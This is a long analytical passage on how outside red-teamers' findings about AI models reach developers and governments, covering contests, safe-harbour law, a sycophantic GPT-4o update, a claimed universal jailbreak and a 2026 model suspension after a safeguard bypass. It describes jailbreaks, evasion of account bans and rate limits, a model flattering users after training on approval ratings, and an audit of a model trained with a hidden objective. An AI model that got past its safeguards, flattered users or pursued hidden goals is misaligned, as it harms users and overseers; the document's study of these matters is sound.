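Contests produce so much material that it is hard to learn more from them than the scores. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an organiser says that one of his team's competitions produced more than 2 million chats or interactions, too many to hire people to read. If a program sorts the chats by the organisers' list, an odd answer that matches nothing on the list may go unread, even if the contestant found it fascinating.

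Developers reuse attacks from the contest, as OpenAI did when testing GPT-5.6. The model resisted them, but OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks, so the result doesn't show that the contest made it safer.

### Public events

In May 2023 the White House announced that leading developers would let the public attack their models at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference. AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI held the event that August with models from eight developers. The participants, who included community college students, looked for 21 kinds of fault, such as factual errors and bias, and scored points as in a hacking contest. The organisers later published a dataset of the conversations that produced harmful content, and this dataset became the basis of a bounty programme in 2024. Outsiders can therefore study the participants' findings, unlike those from Anthropic's and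 OpenAI's bounties.

Organisers disagree about how much guidance to give. "Emily", who helped run a public competition, preferred loose instructions because she hoped people would find harms the organisers hadn't considered. "Paras", who worked on responsible AI at a company, found a list helpful for covering known problems. But he noticed that people with a list tend to report only what is on it, even when organisers encourage them to look further.

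Critics call some red-teaming "security theater", meaning that it reassures people without making anything safer. "Will", a cybersecurity specialist, told Singh and colleagues that red-teaming was "kind of a waste of time" because developers had no process for acting on the results. He was talking about red-teaming in general, but the criticism seems to apply especially to public events. These usually take place after the company has built the model, and the company gets good publicity for taking part whether or not it fixes anything.

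Emily defended her competition by arguing that a wide range of people should keep defining what counts as safe, and that a public contest lets them do so. Singh and colleagues add that the events teach people how models fail, but concede that the public can judge finished systems and has no direct say in those that companies are still developing. They aren't neutral observers, because the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance helped to host the DEF CON event.

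An event can teach hundreds of people about AI without changing any model, so the educational argument, though reasonable, does not address Will's complaint. To address it, a developer would have to publish which faults the public found and what it did about each, then let people test the model again.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, rely mainly on their own specialists. Governments pay these testers, and "Philip", one of Singh and colleagues' interviewees, recommended public funding to avoid the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay for their own scrutiny. But both bodies need developers' cooperation to see more than customers can, and developers decide what to fix.

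This route has produced some documented changes. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that the two institutes had tested versions of its models with and without filters. It said it had restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak they found, instead of patching a single gap. OpenAI reported in the same month that CAISI had found two security faults in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The developers had an interest in appearing responsive, but their accounts are more specific than anything David heard about his own findings.

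People without an official position mostly reach the institutes through competitions such as Gray Swan's. A contestant's attacks may inform a government this way, but usually as part of the combined results.

### Probing, subject knowledge and local knowledge

These routes draw on three kinds of knowledge, which Singh and colleagues call AI, domain and cultural expertise. People who are good at probing know where a model is likely to fail and how to make it fail. Subject experts, such as virologists, can judge whether an answer is correct or dangerous. People with local or cultural knowledge can recognise an insult or a false statement about their town that a developer would miss.

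Having one kind of knowledge does not give a person the others. A skilled jailbreaker might get a model to give medical advice without knowing that the dose was wrong. "Zhì", an expert on AI governance, complained that developers recruited testers with no training in testing, which left little reason to trust the results. Roxana, a physician and machine learning researcher, had the opposite worry. She had read many papers reporting that models do well on questions from the American medical licensing exam, and said that these questions don't reflect how doctors practise medicine.

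People misjudge danger when they confuse getting past a model's refusals with getting useful help from it. One interviewee told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a model may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with something fictional that would never work. Another said that only professionals could judge whether instructions for making a poison gas were accurate. A programme that counts every such answer as a success measures how well people can get past refusals, but not how much the answers would help a criminal.

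SeedAI and a local organisation called Black Tech Street ran an event centred on local knowledge in the Greenwood District of Tulsa, Oklahoma. The organisers called it purple-teaming because participants combined red-teaming with uses of AI in important areas of Black life. One participant asked a model about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia that now lies under the reservoir Lake Lanier, and the model could not answer. At DEF CON, a student from a small town in India asked about her town and got only a general reply.

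These are single questions, so they can't show how often models fail this way. But the student could see immediately that the reply was empty, while a developer who had never heard of the town might have found it acceptable. Other examples involve offence. In a 2023 contest called Adversarial Nibbler, participants looked for innocent-seeming requests that made image models produce harmful pictures. A request for people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist images of Black people. Somebody who didn't know the American stereotype could easily have approved both the request and the pictures.

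A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. An interviewee in China told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that he had asked a model, in English and in Chinese, whether long use of a mobile phone would affect his eyesight. The English answer was that it would inevitably ruin his sight, with a sarcastic remark that going blind now would save trouble later. The Chinese answer was that he shouldn't worry and could use his phone as much as he liked. A tester who knew only one of the languages would have missed one of these problems.

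Local knowledge is the closest of the three to what the Cumbrian farmers had. The farmers knew the place where people would have to follow the advice of the ministry's radiation scientists. The comparison is imperfect because the farmers were a small group of specialists, while millions of people can recognise an insult in their own language. A better match is the local election officials who took part in the AI Democracy Projects, a set of tests that compared five models' answers to the same questions about voting. Like the farmers, these officials know from their work how general rules apply in one place.

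### From a conversation to a success rate

Before developers can use a finding to train or test a model, somebody usually has to turn it into data. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. All had computer science backgrounds, and 15 were doctoral students. Only three came from industry, so the study is better evidence about academic research than about what developers do internally.

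Most of them treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts, and judged the search by how many attacks succeeded and how varied those attacks were. Nineteen of the 22 tested only a single message and the model's reply. This leaves out reading each reply and deciding what to try next, which jailbreakers described in 2022 as part of the skill. A dataset of single messages may preserve a prober's last message without the exchanges that led to it.

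A dataset also reflects its creators' judgments about what counts as harm. People who reused an existing dataset generally kept its categories and rarely questioned them. One interviewee chose mostly prompts about illegal acts because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright because the labels didn't match his understanding of the law. A team collecting examples of stigma kept those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. These choices may all be defensible, but someone who later downloads the dataset doesn't see the reasons for them.

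Next, somebody has to decide which attacks succeeded. Eight interviewees had people do at least part of this, often students or colleagues. Many relied on programs because there were too many answers to read. The simplest programs look for harmful words, so they make many mistakes. Others use a language model as the judge, and the model can give the same prompt different scores at different times. One interviewee warned that researchers often adopt such judges without first testing how good they are.

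Finally, the results become a success rate, which can leave out exactly what the prober knew. Suppose a tester discovers that a model gives dangerous advice whenever someone writes in a particular dialect. In a dataset of 1,000 prompts, ten are in that dialect, and the model fails on only those ten. Its failure rate is 1 per cent. Another model that fails on ten unrelated prompts has the same rate, even though the tester could tell a developer exactly what to fix in the first model.

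Some loss is worth accepting because, unlike a prober's intuition, a dataset can be rerun on every new model, and people who could never have found the attacks can use it to check for old faults. Developers could avoid much of the loss by storing the whole conversation, the number of failed attempts and the tester's own explanation with each prompt. The explanation might be wrong, but others could then test it.

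None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming, though several thought it would help. The datasets therefore preserve some of what skilled probers know, but often leave out what a doctor or a local election official would have noticed.

### People who carry findings to decision-makers

The Cumbrian farmers needed an intermediary who could talk to scientists. Testers need one too, whether a member of a company's safety team, a contest organiser or an official at a government institute. This intermediary needs interactional expertise in at least two fields. They have to understand red-teamers well enough to tell a new weakness from a reworded old one, and to ask how many attempts failed. They also have to know enough about the subject of the model's answer, or know whom to ask, to find out whether the answer would help anyone do harm.

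The people who make the decisions have different concerns. Paras told Singh and colleagues that "you cannot make a policy on one example". When a red-teamer at his company reported something strange, others would look for similar cases and check whether they fitted a known kind of harm. If not, the company had to define a new one, which took a very long time. Only then could it measure how common the problem was. Staff could not measure every problem at once, so measuring one delayed the others. A finding might therefore wait for months if a go-between couldn't explain why it was urgent.

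Developers and governments also lack a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour, while others make a model much more dangerous. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale so that companies and officials can discuss the risks in the same terms. It has also opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that could help with cyberattacks. A scale would make the go-between's job easier, but someone still has to understand a jailbreak well enough to rate it correctly.

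Developers can also learn of a real problem and still fix it badly. Critics had pointed out that image generators asked for a chief executive tended to draw a white man. One remedy was to add words about diversity to users' requests without telling them. In February 2024 Google's Gemini depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races, and most observers blamed this remedy. Google admitted that Gemini had shown a range of people where it clearly should not have. The critics had complained about pictures of present-day chief executives, and any of them could have told Google that the remedy made no sense for pictures of the German army in the 1940s.

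## How it is shut out or discounted

Someone who wants to study ChatGPT or Claude needs an account, which the developer can close, whereas the Cumbrian farmers needed nobody's permission to watch their own sheep. Developers can therefore stop outsiders from learning about a model. What outsiders do learn may still have no effect when it reaches a developer or a government. Either may trust a measurement over a tester's judgement, disbelieve the person who reports a finding, or listen only to people with the right accreditation.

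### Terms of service and account bans

Developers' terms of service usually forbid people from bypassing a model's safeguards, whatever their purpose. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The terms let a company close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or even sue. Some companies promised not to sue people who tested their systems in good faith, but these promises mostly covered ordinary security faults, such as a way into someone else's account, and left out jailbreaks and hateful output.

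Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, but one case is public. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning. It also changed its terms to threaten anyone whose deliberate infringement cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project.

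Other researchers may give up sooner, since losing an account would also stop them from using it for other things. According to Longpre and colleagues, some may choose milder subjects than the ones they think important, or share results only with close contacts. They base this on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They point out that this leaves out anyone the rules put off entirely, so nobody knows how much research the rules have prevented. They also write that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

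They proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith, report what they find promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close these testers' accounts. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a role that Meta's and Anthropic's policies gave them at the time.

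The legal promise would depend on what people did, so a self-taught jailbreaker would have the same protection as a professor. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company has to tell a researcher from a criminal who types the same words. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities, non-profits or government bodies could approve researchers in advance. That would probably favour people with credentials, since a university is most likely to vouch for its own staff. Their alternative was an independent appeal for people who had lost an account, which could consider what someone did but would come only after the work had stopped.

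In 2025 Longpre and others followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, about what happens after someone finds a flaw. They proposed a standard report form, to help developers reproduce and sort findings, and reporting programmes that accept many more kinds of flaw. They also proposed a way to pass a report to everyone it might concern. Currently, a person who finds an attack that works on several companies' models may have to report it to each developer separately, under different rules.

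### The Copyright Office's decision

Two American laws have added to researchers' worries. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks that protect copyrighted works, though the government considers requests for exemptions every three years. The worry had some basis. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking.

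Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. Security companies and academic researchers joined him and asked for it to cover research on other harmful output too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. The opponents included organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that the exemption would extend to any disc player with AI in it.

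The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the petition on the ground that the researchers were not breaking any lock the section protects.

| Barrier | How researchers said they got round it | Why the Office thought section 1201 did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Opening a new account after a ban, or using a colleague's | Most courts that had considered the point held that entering a valid password does not circumvent a login system |
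| Limits on how fast people can send requests | Adding pauses, or switching internet addresses | Someone who adds pauses is keeping to the limit, and the limits do not control access to a work in the sense of the law |
| Filters and safety training | Jailbreak prompts | A nearly infinite variety of prompts get through anyway, and nothing showed that the system processes a jailbreak differently |

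The Office concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service and their power to close accounts, which an exemption would not change. It cited Southen, who had carried on despite the bans. It also cited researchers who cut short their tests of a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. These researchers had not said that fear of section 1201 stopped them. A Hacking Policy Council (2024) letter had pointed to how many people had signed an appeal for legal protection. The signatures showed that many people were worried, but not that section 1201 had stopped any of them.

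Suzy Wilson, a lawyer at the Copyright Office, said the refusal to grant an exemption was not a judgement on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Hacking Policy Council, which represents security interests, welcomed the Office's reasoning. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra wrote that researchers threatened under section 1201 for using jailbreak prompts could now cite the Office's analysis. But such a recommendation protects researchers less than an exemption would. It does not cover people who break encryption for AI research unrelated to security, and it does not change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

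### Protection by late 2026

Some developers have made small concessions. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the wording was ambiguous. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre then made the case to the federal government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), pointing out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but not research on AI safety. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

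HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if someone else does. HackerOne has a commercial interest in more testing, but the promise is useful because it covers unexpected behaviour as well as break-ins. Adoption is voluntary, and the company's chief legal officer told CyberScoop (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*) that the Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

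OpenAI and Anthropic have kept more control. OpenAI commissions work from red-teamers it has chosen, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks people who find a security fault to do only what is needed to prove it exists, and to agree with the company on when to publish it. Under either arrangement, a person can report a fault but may not be free to keep exploring afterward, which is how many jailbreakers say they learn.

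The law has changed less. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* describes the next round of exemptions, which is open for public comment until March 2027. The Office intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the one for security research should be renewed from October 2027 to October 2030. In Congress, a draft bill of June 2026 would protect whistleblowers employed by AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, but not outsiders who only have a chat account.

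### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies can discount the concerns of even authorised, paid testers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed before the release that something was wrong.

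OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company decided to go ahead with the update. It had tested the update on standard sets of questions, run safety checks, and run an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with other people's. Experienced staff had also spent a long time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The question sets gave good results and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the staff said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

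None of the testers identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but no test before release measured it, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Managers chose to rely on the measurements rather than on an unease that the testers could not define.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see problems with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

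OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI also looks at these ratings in its A/B tests, so it was treating approval as a sign that the training had worked after partly training the model to win approval.

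The A/B test's numbers also came from human judgements, made by people who each reacted quickly to single answers. The staff had spent much longer with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. One flattering answer can please a reader, but a tester who has read fifty may start to find them suspicious.

Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results outweigh the vibe checks. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, was more sympathetic to the managers. Odd models are common during development and hard to diagnose, and testers can talk themselves into thinking that a model is good or bad. OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to look at before the release, and nearly all were favourable. Its testers' unease about this update would mean little if they felt the same way about every update, and OpenAI has not said how often they were uneasy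 about updates that turned out to be fine.

Yet a vague warning can justify delaying a release even when it would not justify cancelling it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a week's delay to investigate does 1 unit of harm and releasing a faulty update does 20. If the investigation would find any fault, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 5 per cent. Managers could think the testers were probably mistaken and still be right to give them a week to find out what was bothering them.

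OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour, including personality problems, as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce small updates as well as large ones. Outsiders can see the announcements but can't tell whether a tester's doubts have since stopped a release.

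The story resembles the bentonite trial in Cumbria, where scientists went ahead after farmers warned them that fenced sheep would waste away. In both cases, the people in charge had a measurement that seemed to answer the question, and they set aside a warning based on long experience. But the farmers said what would go wrong and why, so the scientists could have tested the warning by changing the fences. The testers gave OpenAI much less detail to act on. They were also the company's own experts, so prejudice against uncertified outsiders can't explain why their warning was set aside.

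OpenAI's staff also differed somewhat on the cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes one model designer, who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and the company's head of model behaviour, who said it "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using feedback from users. The testers' sense that something was off did not depend on any of these explanations, and they could have been worth listening to without knowing the cause, as the farmers were.

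### Pliny's claim to have broken every model

Pliny the Liberator is a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for publicly jailbreaking new models, often within hours of their release. On 24 July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a technique that worked on all models, and withheld it pending disclosure. No independent confirmation of the claim seems to have appeared.

Outsiders could not judge the claim that the technique works on all models, because they had nothing to try. "All models" might mean the handful most people use or every model anyone can download. "Works" might mean that a model said something rude, or that it gave accurate help with a weapon. A technique that succeeds once in 200 attempts on each model would also, in some sense, work on all of them. Screenshots would not have settled any of this, since people can pick the best ones or fake them.

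Pliny's record makes the claim more believable than it would be from a stranger. But FAR.AI reported that same month that none of its 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI had to choose its attacks in advance, though, so they might not have included a new technique. Withholding the technique isn't evidence either way, because an honest discoverer would keep a dangerous technique secret until developers could respond, and someone with nothing to disclose would have to keep quiet too.

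Pliny could have shown more without publishing the technique, for example by publishing a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a text. Nobody can practically work out the text from the hash, but once the author reveals the text, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the author had it when the hash was published. OpenAI and a team of contestants disagree about who first found the attack that GPT-Red rediscovered or invented, and dated hashes from both would have settled the matter. However, a hash shows only when someone wrote a text, not whether the technique it describes works.

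To show that the technique works, Pliny would need a test run by someone both sides trust. That person could choose ten models and, for each, ten forbidden requests that Pliny had not seen. They would watch Pliny apply the technique, with a fixed number of attempts, and publish only the number of successes on each model. They would have to see enough to rule out cheating and promise not to reveal the technique. Success on 95 of the 100 requests would be good evidence for the claim, while success on 40 would show that Pliny had exaggerated but would still matter to developers.

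### When disbelief is unfair

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described a wrong she called testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about their social identity, such as race, sex or class. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, although the evidence shows he could not have committed the crime. In another example, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley has killed the man she loves, but the man's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

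Fricker did not think every mistaken disbelief was an injustice, since a hearer can weigh the evidence honestly and still get it wrong. The jury in the novel had good evidence and ignored it because of who Robinson was. People who doubted Pliny in July had almost no evidence, so they could reasonably withhold judgment on the claim. Treating it as false because its author uses a pseudonym would have been a mistake, since a pseudonym has no bearing on whether a technique works.

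Readers can test their doubts about a jailbreaker's claim by imagining that a professor at a well-known university had made it with the same evidence. If they would believe the professor but not the jailbreaker, they need a reason. One possible reason is that a professor who invents a result under their own name can lose their job, whereas someone with a week-old account can abandon it and open another. But someone who has used the same account for years also has a reputation to lose, so they deserve more trust than someone with a new one.

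The same check applies to companies. OpenAI has reported that GPT-Red did much better than human contestants, but outsiders have to take its word for the figures. It described its method in a paper by named researchers, which is more than Pliny offered, and readers can look for weaknesses in it. Anyone who accepts the figures without question but demands a full demonstration from a jailbreaker is trusting the company because of its name.

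Fricker's idea applies less directly to Pliny than to some less famous people. A pseudonym conceals a person's race, sex and schooling, and may even protect them from prejudice. A writer is easier to dismiss if their report is in clumsy English, or is about an insult that only speakers of a certain dialect would notice. The researchers who kept only examples of stigma that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States may have unintentionally dismissed people in this way. To tell prejudice from sound rejection, someone would have to compare how often developers reject equally good reports from different kinds of people, but developers don't publish the reports they reject.

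### Accreditation

Governments and developers have begun to give outside evaluators a formal role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that third-party evaluators work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to admitting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could see far more than a bounty hunter can, so companies will want to know a lot about them before admitting them.

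A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have set up voluntary panels to test and certify AI models, and given companies that took part some legal protection. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill had stalled and that Fathom, the non-profit behind it, planned to try again in California and elsewhere. In 2026 California and Illinois enacted laws that move towards registers of auditors and mandatory audits.

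Congress might override some of this. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would create its own audits under CAISI, with $300 million over three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It is still a draft, and its auditing rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

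These schemes seem too new for anyone to have documented a skilled person being turned away. Whether they exclude uncertified experts will depend largely on whether they accredit organisations or individuals. An accredited organisation can hire a self-taught jailbreaker and take responsibility for the work, but a register of individuals that requires a degree or professional qualification would exclude the same person, however skilled.

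Regulators could test applicants' skills. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a similar test that Anthropic ran. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate. Three teams found it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data. A regulator could likewise plant faults in a test model and count how many each applicant found. It would have to give all applicants the same access, since otherwise the results might reflect differences in access rather than skill.

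Besides finding faults, however, an auditor has to be independent of the company, keep its secrets, document the work so that others can check it, and accept liability for mistakes. Many of the jailbreakers interviewed in 2022 kept no orderly records. An accreditation scheme can fairly require all four duties without requiring a degree, because people can learn record-keeping much faster than they can become good at breaking models.

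### The case for keeping people out

Developers have good reasons to be selective, the most practical being that open invitations attract weak reports. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying for reports of security faults in January 2026 after people flooded them with worthless reports written by AI. By mid-2025, only about 5 per cent of that year's reports had turned out to describe real faults. At that rate, a developer that spent half an hour on each report would need ten hours, on average, to find one real fault. Staff who review weak reports all day are also likely to start skimming and may miss an important one.

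A better procedure could remove most of this burden. The developer could require every report to include the exact conversation and the number of failed attempts, then have a program rerun the conversation before anyone reads the report. People whose reports repeatedly fail this test could go to the back of the queue. This would work well for jailbreaks, which a program can easily repeat, but poorly for a slow change over weeks of conversation. A lonely user's report of such a change might be what the developer needs to read.

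Claims that nobody can check are a separate problem. A developer that acted on every dramatic claim would let anyone with a large following direct its work. A sealed test like the one Pliny could have taken could check whether a technique works, and would require some staff time and a trusted observer. No such test is available for the claim that a model is suffering or secretly wants to be free. Developers who decline to act on a jailbreaker's word alone about that are not discounting any skill the jailbreaker has shown.

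Malicious applicants are harder to deal with. A person who wants to poison someone has good reason to pose as a safety researcher, and may behave exactly like one until they use the answer. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour would protect only people who obey the law and the reporting rules, so criminals would face the same penalties as now. That works for offences a court can deal with afterwards, but is much less reassuring for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. If a developer protected 10,000 testers from account bans and only one in 1,000 was malicious, ten malicious people would be free to keep trying.

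Developers can reduce this risk by giving people access in stages. Newcomers could start with the public model and get a version with fewer safeguards only after they have built a record of useful reports and the developer has checked their identity. The developer could keep that identity private, so that jailbreakers who use pseudonyms could keep using them in public. A patient criminal could still pass every stage, as a corrupt employee can, and some honest people would refuse to reveal who they are.

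The best reason for secrecy is that the details themselves can be dangerous. A software company can often fix a flaw within days and then let the person who found it publish. An AI developer may need much longer to make a model resist a new kind of jailbreak, and the same technique may work on openly available models, whose copies nobody can recall. A ninety-day wait before publication may therefore be too short, and in the worst cases no wait may be long enough.

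Testers can avoid some of this danger by using harmless stand-ins. A developer can train a model to withhold an invented recipe as strictly as it withholds instructions for a nerve agent, then let anyone try to extract the recipe and discuss openly how they did it. This would let uncertified people practise, compete and prove their skill. But a model may withhold the recipe differently from real instructions for a poison, and extracting it doesn't show whether the model's chemistry is right. A few people would still have to test the real subject in secret.

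## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 a jailbreak finding prompted the US government to explicitly limit the release of a leading AI model for the first time, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Amazon researchers found a way past some of its safeguards, and on 12 June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw it from all users. The model returned on 1 July with an additional filter.

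Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had repeatedly said Mythos-class models were too good at hacking to release to the public. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. In Fable 5, filters called classifiers catch requests that could help with a cyberattack and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon has not published its report, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic and a security expert Anthropic showed it to.

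### From a phone call to an export control

Herrera and Nolan, citing people familiar with Amazon, write that the company promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos, and he did the same day. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays Politico's differing account, in which Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning.

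On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

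The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government and was assuming that the order was based on a report it had seen.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Both sides accepted that the researchers had got Fable 5 to do something it had at first refused. This showed that the behaviour can occur, which is the easiest to establish of the five kinds of claim a prober can make. Politico reported, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not persuade officials because they felt they had "proof". The officials had proof of a bypass, but Amodei was arguing about how much it mattered.

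Talks in Washington the following Monday ended without agreement. Officials still believed that people could disable some of the model's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*, a press report reposted by the University of Georgia. They needed to know how many other dangerous tasks the jailbreak worked on, and whether it gave an attacker anything that other models would not. More proof that it worked could not have settled the argument, because Anthropic had already conceded that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to some narrow jailbreaks.

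### Narrow or broad

Measuring how broad a jailbreak is requires trying it on many kinds of harmful task, including ones its inventors did not have in mind, and counting how often the model fails. Amazon had the technique, and Anthropic had the model and its records of customer use, which it kept for 30 days. The government's testers at CAISI could have asked both companies for help. Independent researchers did not have the technique and, after Friday night, did not have the model either. The suspension therefore stopped outsiders from testing how broad the jailbreak was, which was the point in dispute.

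Anthropic's evidence that the jailbreak was narrow came mostly from before the launch. It said its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* gives the figure as 1,000 hours. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, and hours of testing are weak evidence without the number of attempts and the skill of the people making them. Anthropic's earlier filters also withstood thousands of hours of attack before someone found a universal jailbreak of a later version. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find one for Fable 5.

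FAR.AI later tested Fable 5 with 1,500 attacks and found no universal jailbreak, which fits Anthropic's claim. But officials didn't have that result in June, and Anthropic had added the new filter before the test.

The discovery of a narrow jailbreak should have made officials only a little more worried about a broad one. Anthropic had said at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, and they probably would have done so whether or not the safeguards were good at stopping broad ones. It was somewhat more worrying that the discovery took only three days, and officials could reasonably have suspected that the model had other jailbreaks.

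### Whether other models could do the same

Testers can more easily check whether a jailbreak offers attackers anything new, because they can give the same task to other models. Anthropic says it did this and that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also tested whether models could reproduce the one piece of code that demonstrated an exploit, and all of them could, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller and older model.

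No independent group seems to have repeated these tests, and without Amazon's report nobody could repeat them exactly. But about a hundred security professionals, from companies such as Nvidia, Google and Sophos, backed the general point in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Fortune*, reports their view that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good. The signatories knew from their own work what other models could do, but few if any could have read Amazon's report, so they couldn't confirm the researchers' findings.

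The comparison also doesn't show whether the bypass gave access to Mythos's rarer abilities. Anthropic says the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and models that all find an easy flaw may not all find a hard one. To test for those abilities, someone would have to use the bypass to look for difficult flaws that other models miss. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such abilities, but it has not described a test of this kind.

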